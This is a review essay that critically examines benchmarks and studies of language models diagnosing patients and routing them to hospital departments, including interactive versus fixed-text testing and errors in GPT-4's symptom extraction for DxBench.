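CRAFT-MD contains 2,000 written case descriptions, or vignettes, from twelve specialties. Johri and colleagues had each model diagnose from the vignette and, separately, from a conversation with the simulated patient, which they repeated five times per case. They also tried two conditions in between. In one, the model saw only the patient's first message. In the other, GPT-3.5 rewrote what the patient had said in the conversation as a single paragraph. The results for GPT-4, in a version from 2023, were:

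| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| Written vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation, asking its own questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The conversation rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's first message only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With four answer options, asking questions raised GPT-4's accuracy by 10.7 points over the first message alone, about a third of the 30-point gap between the first message and the vignette. Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph added another 4.2 points, so some of the difficulty came from facts being scattered over many messages. The remaining 15 points are probably mostly due to information that never came up in the conversation.

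Part of the loss may come from facts that GPT-4 was not instructed to ask for. Its instructions listed age, sex, symptoms, medical history, medication and family history, but some of the vignettes also contain examination findings and laboratory results.

The other models also lost accuracy, with GPT-3.5 falling by 19 points, Mistral-7B by 21 and LLaMA-2-7B by 8. With four options, Mistral-7B did slightly better from the first message alone (44.8%) than after asking questions (42.6%).

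Later experiments also found that models do worse when they have to ask for information. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Hospital* that GPT-4 and other models did markedly worse in interactive tests based on Chinese medical records than in non-interactive ones. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 468 cases. Every model was less accurate when it had to request the evidence, with an average drop of 12.75 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. In many cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the full text, its diagnosis in conversation was plainly wrong rather than partially correct. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models did not become more cautious when they had less information.

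Hx2Dx Arena tested the newest models and found the largest losses. Ravenda and colleagues ran seven models on 1,000 cases, once with the whole script and all test results in a single prompt and once as a conversation. They counted partially correct diagnoses as successes because the journal's diagnoses often specify a tissue type or a genetic variant.

| Model | Complete case | Own conversation | Loss (points) | GLM's conversation |
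|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

GPT-6 Luna was the best model on complete cases but only third in conversation. A buyer who relied on the complete-case scores would pick the wrong model for interviewing patients. When only fully correct diagnoses counted, GLM 5.3 Flash still led in conversation with 36.6%, compared with 27.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

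The journal chose these difficult cases for their educational value, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how well the models diagnose everyday complaints. Ravenda and colleagues also note that larger reasoning models still need to be tested.

### Does the loss come from poor questions?

A model that does worse with the conversation than with the complete case may have asked poor questions, or it may have obtained the right facts and misread them. To separate these possibilities, Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted, removed its final diagnosis, and had the other six models diagnose from them. The last column of the table gives the results.

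Every model improved. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. GPT-6 Luna did about as well with GLM's conversations as GLM did. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that gathering information is the main bottleneck, ahead of reasoning.

This seems largely right for the three weakest models, which recovered between 65% and 71% of their loss with GLM's conversations. GPT-6 Luna recovered only 24%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15%. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to evidence that even the best interviewer left undiscovered. That is plausible, but the complete case has other advantages, since it presents everything in one organised prompt and includes every test from the original investigation, some of which may point straight to the disease. In CRAFT-MD, rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised GPT-4's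 score by four points. The same check on Hx2Dx Arena would show how much of the remaining loss comes from presentation.

The experiment may also overstate how much good questions helped the weaker models. GLM's conversations included its written interpretations of X-rays and other images, so a model that reads images badly got help interpreting them as well as better evidence.

Asking more questions did not ensure an accurate diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracies differed by more than 20 points. Within each model, conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a right one, and for most models they were slightly longer, probably because hard cases prompt both more questions and more mistakes. However, GLM requested markedly more tests than any other model, so part of its skill lay in choosing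 investigations, which a symptom record does not measure.

Other researchers find that models often fail to use evidence they already have, and on MuZhi, Dxy and DxBench the models' own questions often added little accuracy. Both findings suggest that better questions alone may not fully correct poor diagnosis, though neither contradicts the results for the weaker models in Hx2Dx Arena.

### Scoring the questions themselves

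If gathering information is a separate skill, it makes sense to score it separately. Symptom recall does this for symptom records, using the original doctor's questions as the standard. According to the DxFormer paper, most earlier systems found less than 30% of the implicit symptoms, often because they rushed to a diagnosis after one or two questions.

*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the patient's final diagnosis and asks it to reconstruct how the doctors reached it. The model has up to 15 turns to request history, examinations and tests from a published case report. Since it already knows the diagnosis, a poor result cannot come from failing to recognise the disease.

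On 225 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 66.5% of the documented findings, Kimi K2.5 66.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.5% and GPT-4.1 mini 57.7%. The models usually stopped early, using 10 to 12 of their 15 turns on average, even though they had missed a third or more of the findings. They requested a physical examination in only 25% to 42% of the cases whose reports contained one.

Wang and colleagues also ran a checklist that made the same requests for every patient. On 16 cases, all four models found more than the checklist did in the same number of turns. The advantage was 21 percentage points for Kimi, 16 for Gemini, 10 for Claude and 2 for GPT-4.1 mini, though the last two could be due to chance. Sixteen cases are very few, but a checklist is a useful comparison that most interactive tests lack.

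DiagTrace shares a weakness with symptom recall. In a quarter to a third of their turns, the models asked for information that the case report did not contain. Some of those requests may have been good medicine that the original doctors skipped or the report left out.

*Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents EPAG, which scores a model's interview against a medical standard instead of the original doctor's questions. Clinicians listed the information needed to diagnose each of 26 diseases and rated each item as medium or high importance. The tested model interviews a simulated patient and earns a point for each piece of information that matches an item. In the weighted version, high-importance items earn two points. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then makes a diagnosis from the interview. A language model wrote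 the 520 patient profiles, and clinicians reviewed them.

After five questions, GPT-4.1 had the highest unweighted score among eleven models, 4.82, compared with 4.35 for human clinicians conducting the same interviews. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 74.6% of cases correctly from GPT-4.1's interviews and 68.2% from the clinicians'. When Seo and colleagues raised the number of questions from five to nine, the models collected more relevant information, but diagnostic accuracy did not rise. They suggest that a model can fix on a loosely related keyword and ask many questions that match the guideline but do little to distinguish one disease from another.

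The interview format may inflate the information score. The tested model offers a list of possible answers with each question, and the scoring treats every option the patient does not select as an absent symptom. In Seo and colleagues' example, one question about chest tightness counts as five pieces of information, because the patient selects shortness of breath and the scoring marks a racing heart, cold sweats, dizziness and nausea as absent. A model can score well by offering long lists. The scoring also repeats the error of treating unmentioned symptoms as absent, since a patient who selects only the most troublesome symptom may have the others too.

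The MTDiag dataset of Chouayfati and colleagues combines 1.3 million synthetic cases, about 68,000 emergency visits to an American hospital and 415 published case reports. It controls the simulated patient's answers more carefully. A language model wrote the possible statements in advance, and during the test a second model only chooses among them. This should prevent invented symptoms, and people can review the statements beforehand. In the synthetic cases, however, the opening complaint is a randomly selected fact about the patient, which may not be the reason a real person would see a doctor.

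MTDiag's scoring gives a model credit for asking about symptoms of the disease, whether or not the original doctor asked about them. The weights range from 1.0 for a symptom that is always present to 0.1 for a very rare one. A correct diagnosis counts as reliable only if the questions also reached a minimum score, which rules out lucky guesses. Chouayfati and colleagues leave the comparison of models to future work. Their dataset is unrelated to the MTDiag in the DxBench paper's results, which is a diagnostic system that Hou and colleagues published in 2023.

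### The reply from defenders of fixed records

A fixed record gives every model the same information, but in an interactive test the score also depends on the program playing the patient. Zhu and colleagues cite PULSE-CARE, a 2026 study by Dutta and colleagues, in which models' scores changed substantially when the researchers switched patient simulators. In *VeriSim*, models diagnosed less accurately when the simulated patient communicated poorly. A model with an accuracy of 54% in conversation might therefore have scored differently with a more talkative or more forgetful simulated patient.

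The interactive test on DxBench is also harder to repeat later, because the same version of GPT-4 has to play the patient. If OpenAI withdraws that version, new scores will no longer be strictly comparable with the old ones.

An interactive test can still depend on the doctor's earlier work, because many such tests take the opening description from documents written after the diagnosis was known. Zhu and colleagues measured how much this helps models, using emergency admissions to an American hospital. Four language models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right in 25.4% of cases when they saw roughly what staff knew on the patient's arrival, and in 39.7% when they saw a summary like those used in benchmarks. Removing disease names from the texts did not change the gap. The true effect of hindsight may be smaller, because the hospital data contain no doctor's notes from the time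 of arrival, and some of the extra details could have come from an ordinary first conversation.

Online consultations have an advantage over case summaries written by someone who already knew the diagnosis. The patient wrote the opening message before the online doctor had made a diagnosis, and the doctor asked questions before settling on one. However, a symptom record taken from the conversation still includes what the doctor learned by asking those questions.

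These objections apply more to the size of the losses than to the differences between interviewers. In Hx2Dx Arena, Llama 4 Scout and GLM 5.3 Flash questioned the same simulated patient about the same cases, and GLM obtained information that raised Llama's accuracy by 24 points. A faulty simulator cannot easily explain that gain, because both models faced the same faults. Llama also scored 34 points lower when it diagnosed from its own conversation than from the complete case. That loss is less certain, because the simulator's errors affected only the conversation. Tests with simulated patients cannot show how either figure would change with human patients.

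## The case for choosing a department before a disease

A patient who goes to a large Chinese hospital usually has to pick a specialist department before seeing any doctor. A program can help with that choice without naming a disease. Reflux, gastritis and a stomach ulcer can all cause burning behind the breastbone, and gastroenterologists treat all three. If a model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, its best guess at the disease has a 40% chance of being right, but gastroenterology has a 90% chance. The probability of a department is the sum of the probabilities of the diseases it treats:

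P(department) = Σ P(disease)

If each disease belongs to exactly one department, the department is never harder to predict than the disease. The predicted department also looks easy to check, since every hospital has a fixed list of departments and a record of where each patient went.

### Choosing a specialist without a referral

In many Western countries, a general practitioner sees patients first and decides whether to refer them. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes China's direct-access system, in which patients bypass primary care and choose a department themselves, such as nephrology or endocrinology. Nurses at a guidance desk help them, but the job requires some knowledge of every department, and the nurses make mistakes when their workload is heavy.

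Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, cite official figures of 4.26 billion hospital visits in 2023. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, recorded 35,418 questions at ten reception desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen. A third were triage questions, mostly about which department to visit. One person asked where to go with a swollen sole, and another asked whether a child with allergies should see a surgeon or a paediatrician. Triage questions made up 65% of the total at the general desk near the Shenzhen hospital's entrance and 17% at the surgical desk in Wuhan.

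Researchers often call department routing "triage", but it differs from acuity triage, which ranks patients by urgency. Someone with stable angina and someone having a heart attack both need a cardiologist, but only the second needs one within minutes.

### Testing with a fixed text or a conversation

Researchers can test routing, like diagnosis, on a fixed text or in a conversation. Either way, the model picks a department d from the hospital's list.

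Liu and colleagues track the model's uncertainty during the conversation with entropy,

H = −Σ p(d) ln p(d)

where p(d) is the probability the model gives to department d. The information gain of a question is the fall in entropy after the answer. Suppose the reflux patient's opening message leaves gastroenterology, cardiology and respiratory medicine equally likely. The entropy is then ln 3, or 1.10. If he confirms acid regurgitation and the probabilities move to 80%, 10% and 10%, entropy falls to 0.64, a gain of 0.46. Entropy measures only how sure the model is, and it can be sure of the wrong department.

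### The outpatient referral benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a test of each kind. The fixed-text test has 612 conversations between real patients and a language model already in use as an online guidance desk, and it covers 35 departments. GPT-4o tidied the wording, and two physicians labelled each conversation with a department. The tested model benefits from questions it did not have to ask, as it does when given a full symptom record.

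The interactive test uses 860 anonymised medical records, with GPT-4o playing the patient. Two physicians assigned each record to one of 45 departments at a large hospital and one of 25 at a smaller one. The tested model names a department after the opening complaint and again after each of five further exchanges. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Fixed text | 45 departments, opening complaint | 45 departments, after five exchanges | 25 departments, opening complaint | 25 departments, after five exchanges |
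|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 80.4 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.3 | 59.3 | 55.1 | 69.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Moonshot-v1 | 78.4 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 71.9 | 64.5 |
| o1 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| o1-mini | 76.2 | 59.7 | 68.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
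| BERT | 76.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 75.4 | 62.1 | 40.6 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 77.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-II | 73.3 | 43.3 | 62.4 | 28.8 | 66.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.2 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 9B | 69.0 | 50.2 | 41.0 | 62.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
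| Llama 3.2 90B | 67.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 61.5 | 58.5 |
| Mixtral | 64.7 | 45.0 | 21.5 | 65.1 | 30.5 |
| Apollo | 63.7 | 48.2 | 26.5 | 57.1 | 29.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 59.3 | 51.5 | 5.4 | 64.1 | 13.9 |
| DISC-MedLLM | 52.4 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 4.5 |
| BianQue-2 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Each fixed-text score is an average across four prompt styles. The published average for Yi-1.5, 69.3%, doesn't match its four scores, so the table gives their actual mean.

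The best models reach about 80% on the fixed text. BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018 that can classify a text but not hold a conversation, reached 76%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that large models offer little advantage here. But BERT had to be trained on labelled conversations from the same source. In a separate experiment, it scored 8% after training on 50 conversations, 51% after 200 and 76% after 400. The test set for that experiment had only about 120 cases, so the margin of error is about eight points. A large model needs only the list of departments in its instructions, which helps when a hospital reorganises its clinics.

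Overall accuracy hides poor results for rare departments. A department's F1 score combines the share of its patients that the model sends there with the share of patients sent there who belong there. When Liu and colleagues averaged F1 across departments, giving rare ones the same weight as common ones, o1 scored 57% and GPT-4o scored 44%.

GPT-5 gained seven points by asking questions with the longer list and ten with the shorter one. But the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that language models consistently outperform traditional classifiers when they can ask questions. With 45 departments, 9 of the 22 language models were less accurate after five exchanges than after the opening complaint, and with 25 departments, 11 were. Mixtral's accuracy fell by more than half. The interactive test also didn't include BERT. It could have classified the conversations that GPT-5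 conducted, much as Ravenda and colleagues gave GLM's conversations to other models. That would have helped to show whether GPT-5's gain came from its questions or from its reading of the answers.

The entropy results show that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. With 45 departments, GPT-5's entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.61, equivalent to narrowing 32 equally likely departments to 5. With the shorter list, GPT-3.5 narrowed about 19 departments to 4 while its accuracy fell by six points. BianQue-2 reached an entropy of zero, or complete certainty, with an accuracy of zero. The published values all match logarithms of whole numbers, which suggests that the team counted the remaining departments instead of weighting them by probability.

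Two doctors, two nurses and two laypeople also took the tests. In conversation, on about 30 cases each, the doctors averaged 82%, the nurses 69% and the laypeople 37%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models are far behind professionals, but GPT-5 scored higher than the nurses with both lists. With so few cases, one person's score has a margin of error of about 14 points or more. The human scores on the fixed text are even less usable because they are inconsistent. The laypeople's score is 55% in the main results, but their individual scores in the appendix are 64% and 77%. None of the appendix's percentages is possible with the stated 31 cases.

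### Results from hospitals

*Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a routing system that Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai introduced in October 2022. The system extracts symptoms from the patient's description, converts them to standard terms, and combines them with age and sex to recommend one of 79 departments. The team built it on BERT and used 395,790 hospital records, along with 500 online dialogues to train it on how patients talk about symptoms.

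The records contained a median of four symptoms, but patients' own descriptions contained only one. To imitate these descriptions, the team randomly deleted symptoms from the records, keeping each confirmed symptom with a probability of 50% and each other symptom with a probability of 20%. When the team trained and tested the system on complete records, its first recommendation matched the recorded department in 90.8% of 3,957 test cases. When the team used shortened records for both training and testing, this fell to 75.8%. The 89.45% accuracy in the paper's abstract is the top-3 accuracy on the shortened records.

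Yang and colleagues then compared the system with experienced nurses on 306 patients. General practitioners, who did not know which recommendations came from the nurses, judged the nurses' first choice right for 92.1% of patients and the system's for 90.5%. The comparison was not quite even, because the nurses spoke to the patients directly, while staff rephrased the complaints before entering them into the system. But the system got credit for any subspecialty within the right main department.

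The booking cancellation rate fell from 3.83% in late 2021 to 3.53% in the same weeks of 2022, just after the launch. The system may have prevented some wrong bookings, but patients cancel for many other reasons. It also had few users at first, only 3,590 in January 2023.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on 264 scenarios from 33 departments. Physicians took the scenarios from published case reports and edited them to resemble what a patient would say at registration. GPT-4o answered each scenario three times. Two physicians, with a third to settle disagreements, judged the recommended department correct in 92.6% of the answers. The paper's 100% figure comes from a separate test, in which GPT-4-Turbo calculated an urgency score from vital signs.

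The physicians attributed 43% of GPT-4o's routing errors to relying too heavily on medical history. For example, GPT-4o recommended the gastrointestinal surgery department to a patient who reported drowsiness and hallucinations before falling asleep, and who had previously had cancer at the top of the stomach. Dermatology had the lowest accuracy, 80%, perhaps because rashes are hard to judge from a written description. However, the results for single departments are doubtful, because the paper reports more than 29 scenarios for each of nine departments, which already adds up to more than the total of 264.

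The largest study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models the age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs of 39,375 real emergency patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models chose among 15 destinations, and the study compared their choices with the emergency physician's. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the physician's choice in 67.1% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 66.8%, Gemini 2.5 in 64.5% and Grok 4 in 63.8%. GPT-5 did much worse, with a kappa of 0.42 in its Thinking mode and 0.23 in its Instant mode, compared with 0.62 for Claude.

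These percentages leave out unusable answers, such as the name of a clinic that does not exist. Such answers made up 9.6% of DeepSeek's total and 3.8% of Claude's. Counting them as wrong would lower DeepSeek to about 60% and Claude to about 65%, so the two models are less evenly matched than they look.

Claude did best where the complaint points to one part of the body or the patient is a child, with F1 scores of 0.87 for ophthalmology, 0.85 for paediatrics and 0.81 for ear, nose and throat. It did very badly on Fast Track (0.24) and the Shock Room (0.19). These two destinations depend on how ill the patient is, so the routing score partly measures how well the model judges urgency. But a hospital can't infer from a good routing score that a model will recognise an emergency. Grok chose destinations almost as well as Gemini, but its kappa for urgency was only 0.26, compared with Gemini's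 0.47.

### Randomised trials

Randomised trials of language models in outpatient care have mostly measured outcomes other than the choice of department. At a hospital in Wuhan, Wan and colleagues compared nurses helped by a language model with nurses who worked alone. The trial measured the quality of answers, repeated questions, negative emotion and satisfaction. Patients were more satisfied when the nurses had help, according to Yale Scientific.

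Before the trial, evaluators rated answers to 2,336 triage questions on a five-point scale. The model averaged 4.29 for factual accuracy and the nurses 3.83. Their safety ratings did not differ significantly, and the nurses' answers were slightly easier to read. These ratings are encouraging but don't measure how many patients reached the right specialist.

Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff support, or not use it. The trial involved 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. The chatbot took each patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the fuller reports, so the chatbot saved them about 65 seconds per patient, but patients spent three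 and a half minutes using it.

Patients who used the chatbot rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the control group. Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69, compared with 1.73 in the control group. The second gap is unsurprising because the control reports contained only age and sex. All the patients were already visiting a participating specialist, so the trial could not test whether a chatbot sends people to the right specialist.

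*Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025) registers another trial, in which outpatients at a Chinese hospital are randomly assigned access to a language model before their visit. The trial is about the quality of medical services. A direct test of routing would randomly assign access before patients book and count how many the first specialist has to send elsewhere.

### Is the right department easy to check?

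A program can compare two department names instantly, but more than one department would be suitable for many patients. The reflux patient also has a cough, so a respiratory physician would be a reasonable first choice, and a cardiologist might want to rule out heart disease. The argument that departments are easier to predict than diseases depended on each disease belonging to only one department.

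Physicians often disagree about the department. Liu and colleagues had two physicians with referral experience label 2,000 records for the interactive test, and kept only the 860 they labeled identically. The benchmark therefore leaves out the ambiguous patients, who may have been more than half of the original 2,000. GPT-5's 73% applies to patients whose department is relatively clear.

The Xinhua study also suggests that more than one department can be right for a patient. The general practitioners accepted 98% of the departments the nurses recommended, but these made up only 53% of the departments the practitioners considered right. A typical patient must have had about two acceptable departments, and perhaps more. An answer key with only one department per patient would have counted some of the nurses' good recommendations as wrong.

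The scoring rule may also explain part of the difference between GPT-4o's results. GPT-4o scored 74% on the fixed text of Liu and colleagues, where its answer had to match one label, and 93% when Wang and colleagues had physicians judge each answer. Physicians may approve a plausible recommendation even if they would have chosen another department themselves. The cases also differed, so we can't be sure that the scoring rule accounts for the whole gap.

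A model's score also depends on the hospital's list of departments. GPT-5 was 8.5 points more accurate on the same patients when it chose from one hospital's 25 departments than from another's 45. The smaller hospital has no neurology department, so a patient with seizures might belong in general internal medicine there. The larger one has both a "Joint Surgery Clinic" and a "Joint Specialty Clinic", and an outsider could hardly tell which treats a painful knee. Wang and colleagues' published prompt lists cardiology and cardiovascular medicine separately but omits orthopaedics, even though the test included orthopaedic cases. In Thessaloniki the list included orthopaedics, but the hospital has no orthopaedics department and treats only a few urgent orthopaedic cases, which probably contributed to Claude's F1 score of 0.02 in that category.

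Hospital records create another problem because they list the department the patient visited, which in a direct-access system the patient may have chosen. If people with reflux often book cardiology by mistake and the cardiologist writes the record, a system trained on those records will learn to repeat the mistake. The Thessaloniki study avoids this by using the physician's choice of department. But Nedos and colleagues did not measure how often a second physician would have agreed, so it is unclear how far Claude's 67% is below human agreement. The DxBench labels follow from the diagnosis, so the patient's choice doesn't affect them, but they can be a clue to the disease.

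A fairer answer key would list every department that several physicians consider acceptable, or researchers could follow patients and record which department eventually treated them. Both methods cost much more than matching a single label from a hospital's files, and a large part of the case for testing departments instead of diseases was that this label is cheap.

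## Do the extracted symptoms match what the patient said?

A model that diagnoses from a symptom record has no access to the conversation behind it. If the reflux patient's record wrongly listed chest pain on exertion as present, the model could reasonably diagnose angina, and the test would count that answer as wrong. Errors can also raise a model's score, for example when the record includes a textbook symptom that the patient never mentioned.

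### Kinds of extraction error

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | In the conversation | Faulty record | Faithful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed symptom | The doctor asks how the patient is coping. He says he has to stop for air halfway up the stairs. | No entry | Shortness of breath on exertion |
| Invented symptom | The patient reports burning behind the breastbone. The doctor says it looks like reflux. | Heartburn, acid regurgitation | Heartburn |
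| Denial recorded as presence | The doctor asks about fever. The patient says she has had none. | Fever | Fever, with the status "does not have it" |
| Wrong person | The doctor asks what is wrong with the baby. The mother says she has had a cough herself, and now the baby has a runny nose. | Cough, runny nose | Runny nose |
| Wrong time | The doctor asks about rashes. The patient says he had one last spring, but it cleared up. | Rash | No current rash |
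| Explicit and implicit confused | The patient's first message mentions a cough. The doctor asks whether it is dry. | Cough as an implicit symptom | Cough as an explicit symptom |
| Overly specific term | The doctor asks about pain. The patient says her chest just feels tight. | Angina | Chest tightness |

Some of these errors do more damage than others. Take again a symptom that 60% of patients with disease A have, and 20% of patients with disease B, when the two diseases are equally likely beforehand. If the record omits the symptom when the patient has it, the probability of A is 50% instead of 75%. If the record lists the symptom as present when the patient denied it, the probability of A is 75% instead of 33%, a larger error that also changes the more likely disease from B to A.

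Confusing explicit and implicit symptoms makes little difference in the full-record test, because the model receives both lists. In the explicit-only test, the same error can give the model a symptom that the patient mentioned only later, or leave out one from the opening message.

Overly specific terms are probably the hardest errors to spot. A patient who writes that there is blood when she goes to the toilet could mean blood in her stool or in her urine. Recording this as "haematochezia" (fresh blood from the rectum) assumes the blood was in the stool, but the entry looks reasonable to anyone who reads it later.

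### How GPT-4 extracted the DxBench symptoms

Chen and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4. Each request contained the doctor's diagnosis, the patient's self-report and the conversation, in that order. GPT-4 had to return the disease, a list of "symptoms reported by the patient" and a list of "symptoms inquired by the doctor". All of these had to be in professional terminology. In the sample answer, fever is an explicit symptom, cough is an implicit symptom and the disease is a cold.

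The records could be biased in several ways. These are inferences from the wording, since Chen and colleagues do not report how often each kind of error occurred.

GPT-4 had the diagnosis when it extracted the symptoms, so it could select and interpret them to fit. For a patient with reflux, it might turn a vague "discomfort after meals" into heartburn and leave out a cough, which fits reflux less obviously. The record would then describe a more typical case than the conversation did, and would probably be easier for a model to diagnose.

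In a case study from Chen and colleagues' paper, a language model mistakes a symptom of a possible disease for one the patient has reported. A user tells DiagnosisGPT, the team's diagnostic model, about a lump in the abdomen and severe pain. The model retrieves descriptions of three possible diseases, and the description of intestinal tumours includes rectal bleeding. Its reasoning then lists rectal bleeding among the patient's symptoms, although the user has not mentioned it. The model asks about blood in the stool only afterwards, and the user confirms it. DiagnosisGPT was doing a different task from GPT-4's extraction, so the example shows only that this kind of mistake can happen.

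Giving GPT-4 the diagnosis may have only a small effect on the symptoms it extracts, since telling simulators of laboratory results the final diagnosis made little difference in Zhu and colleagues' test. The diagnosis might even help GPT-4 interpret a misspelt or ambiguous message. Running the extraction on the same conversations with and without the diagnosis would show how many symptoms change and whether the changes make the cases easier.

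Requiring professional terminology encourages overly specific terms, and the diagnosis can influence which term GPT-4 chooses. For example, "blood when I go to the toilet" naturally becomes haematochezia (blood in the stool) if the doctor diagnosed haemorrhoids, but haematuria (blood in the urine) if the doctor diagnosed a bladder infection. A model that later receives only the medical term gets a clue to the diagnosis that the patient's words did not contain.

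GPT-4 also had no list of permitted terms. DxBench has more than four times as many different symptoms as records, while IMCS-21 has fewer than a tenth as many different symptoms as consultations. Much of the difference must come from the far wider range of diseases in DxBench. Some of it is probably due to synonyms, such as "bloating" in one record and "abdominal distension" in another. A language model will usually recognise these as the same complaint, but a program that matches symptoms by name will not.

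The two lists have no place to record whether the patient has a symptom, denies it or is unsure. GPT-4 could have handled a denied fever by leaving it out, writing "no fever" as an entry, or listing "fever" under the symptoms the doctor asked about. The last option follows the instructions literally, because the doctor asked about fever. In IMCS-21, more than a third of the symptoms in the average conversation are denied or uncertain, so extracting symptoms without this information could cause errors in many conversations.

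Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues treat every symptom on such lists as one the patient has. To create training data for DiagnosisGPT, they told GPT-4 to answer "true" if a symptom appeared in a patient's lists and "false" if it did not. In the interactive test on DxBench, the simulated patient also receives the symptoms without a status. If the lists wrongly include fever, the simulated patient will probably confirm it. If GPT-4 left fever out because the patient denied it, a "no" from the simulated patient will happen to be correct. Omitting denials therefore does more harm in the full-record test, where the model cannot ask about them.

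The definitions of explicit and implicit symptoms also leave some cases unclear. When the MuZhi parent answered the question about choking by mentioning vomiting, the vomiting was an implicit symptom by the usual definition. Under the DxBench instructions, it could go in either list, because the parent reported it but the doctor had asked about something else. If GPT-4 put such symptoms in the explicit list, the explicit-only test would give models more information than real patients provide at the start, and asking questions would appear less useful than it is.

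### What the manual check could catch

The manual check removed 281 records. A careful reader can compare a record with the conversation and see that it omits a cough, lists regurgitation that nobody mentioned, or attributes the mother's own symptoms to the patient.

Subtler mistakes are easier to overlook. Each record includes the disease, so the checkers presumably knew the diagnosis, and haematochezia would have looked right to them in a patient with haemorrhoids. They also had to use the same format, which gave them no way to record that a patient had denied a symptom. A checker who found a denied fever among the symptoms could delete it or reject the case. Deleting it would make the listed symptoms accurate but leave the record incomplete.

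Chen and colleagues do not report the checkers' qualifications, how many people read each record, or how often they agreed. The MuZhi and IMCS-21 teams did report how often their annotators agreed, which makes their records easier to trust.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the check. Suppose that all 281 rejected records contained extraction errors, and that the checkers caught a share c of all the faulty records. The number of faulty records left in DxBench is then

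281 × (1 − c) / c

If the checkers caught 90% of the faulty records, about 31 remain, or 3% of the benchmark. If they caught only half, 281 remain, or about a quarter. These estimates would be lower if the checkers rejected some records for other reasons. A second group of readers could estimate the error rate by comparing 100 or 200 published records with their conversations, without seeing the diagnosis. Newer language models would probably extract symptoms better than GPT-4 did in 2024, but that does not correct the records already in DxBench.

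### Error rates in conversations

Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, tested nine models on transcripts of 264 simulated doctor-patient interviews, split into 3,085 short excerpts. Two people independently marked which of 16 symptoms each excerpt mentioned, and a third settled disagreements. The models received simple instructions without examples.

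GPT-4.1 was the best model overall at deciding whether an excerpt mentioned any symptom. The table shows its results for the three most common symptoms. The last two columns are approximate figures calculated from the published percentages.

| Symptom | Excerpts that mention it | Share GPT-4.1 found | Share of its detections that were correct | Missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
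| Pain | 983 | 62% | 90% | 370 | 70 |
| Cough | 707 | 80% | 98% | 140 | 10 |
| Shortness of breath | 520 | 63% | 92% | 190 | 30 |

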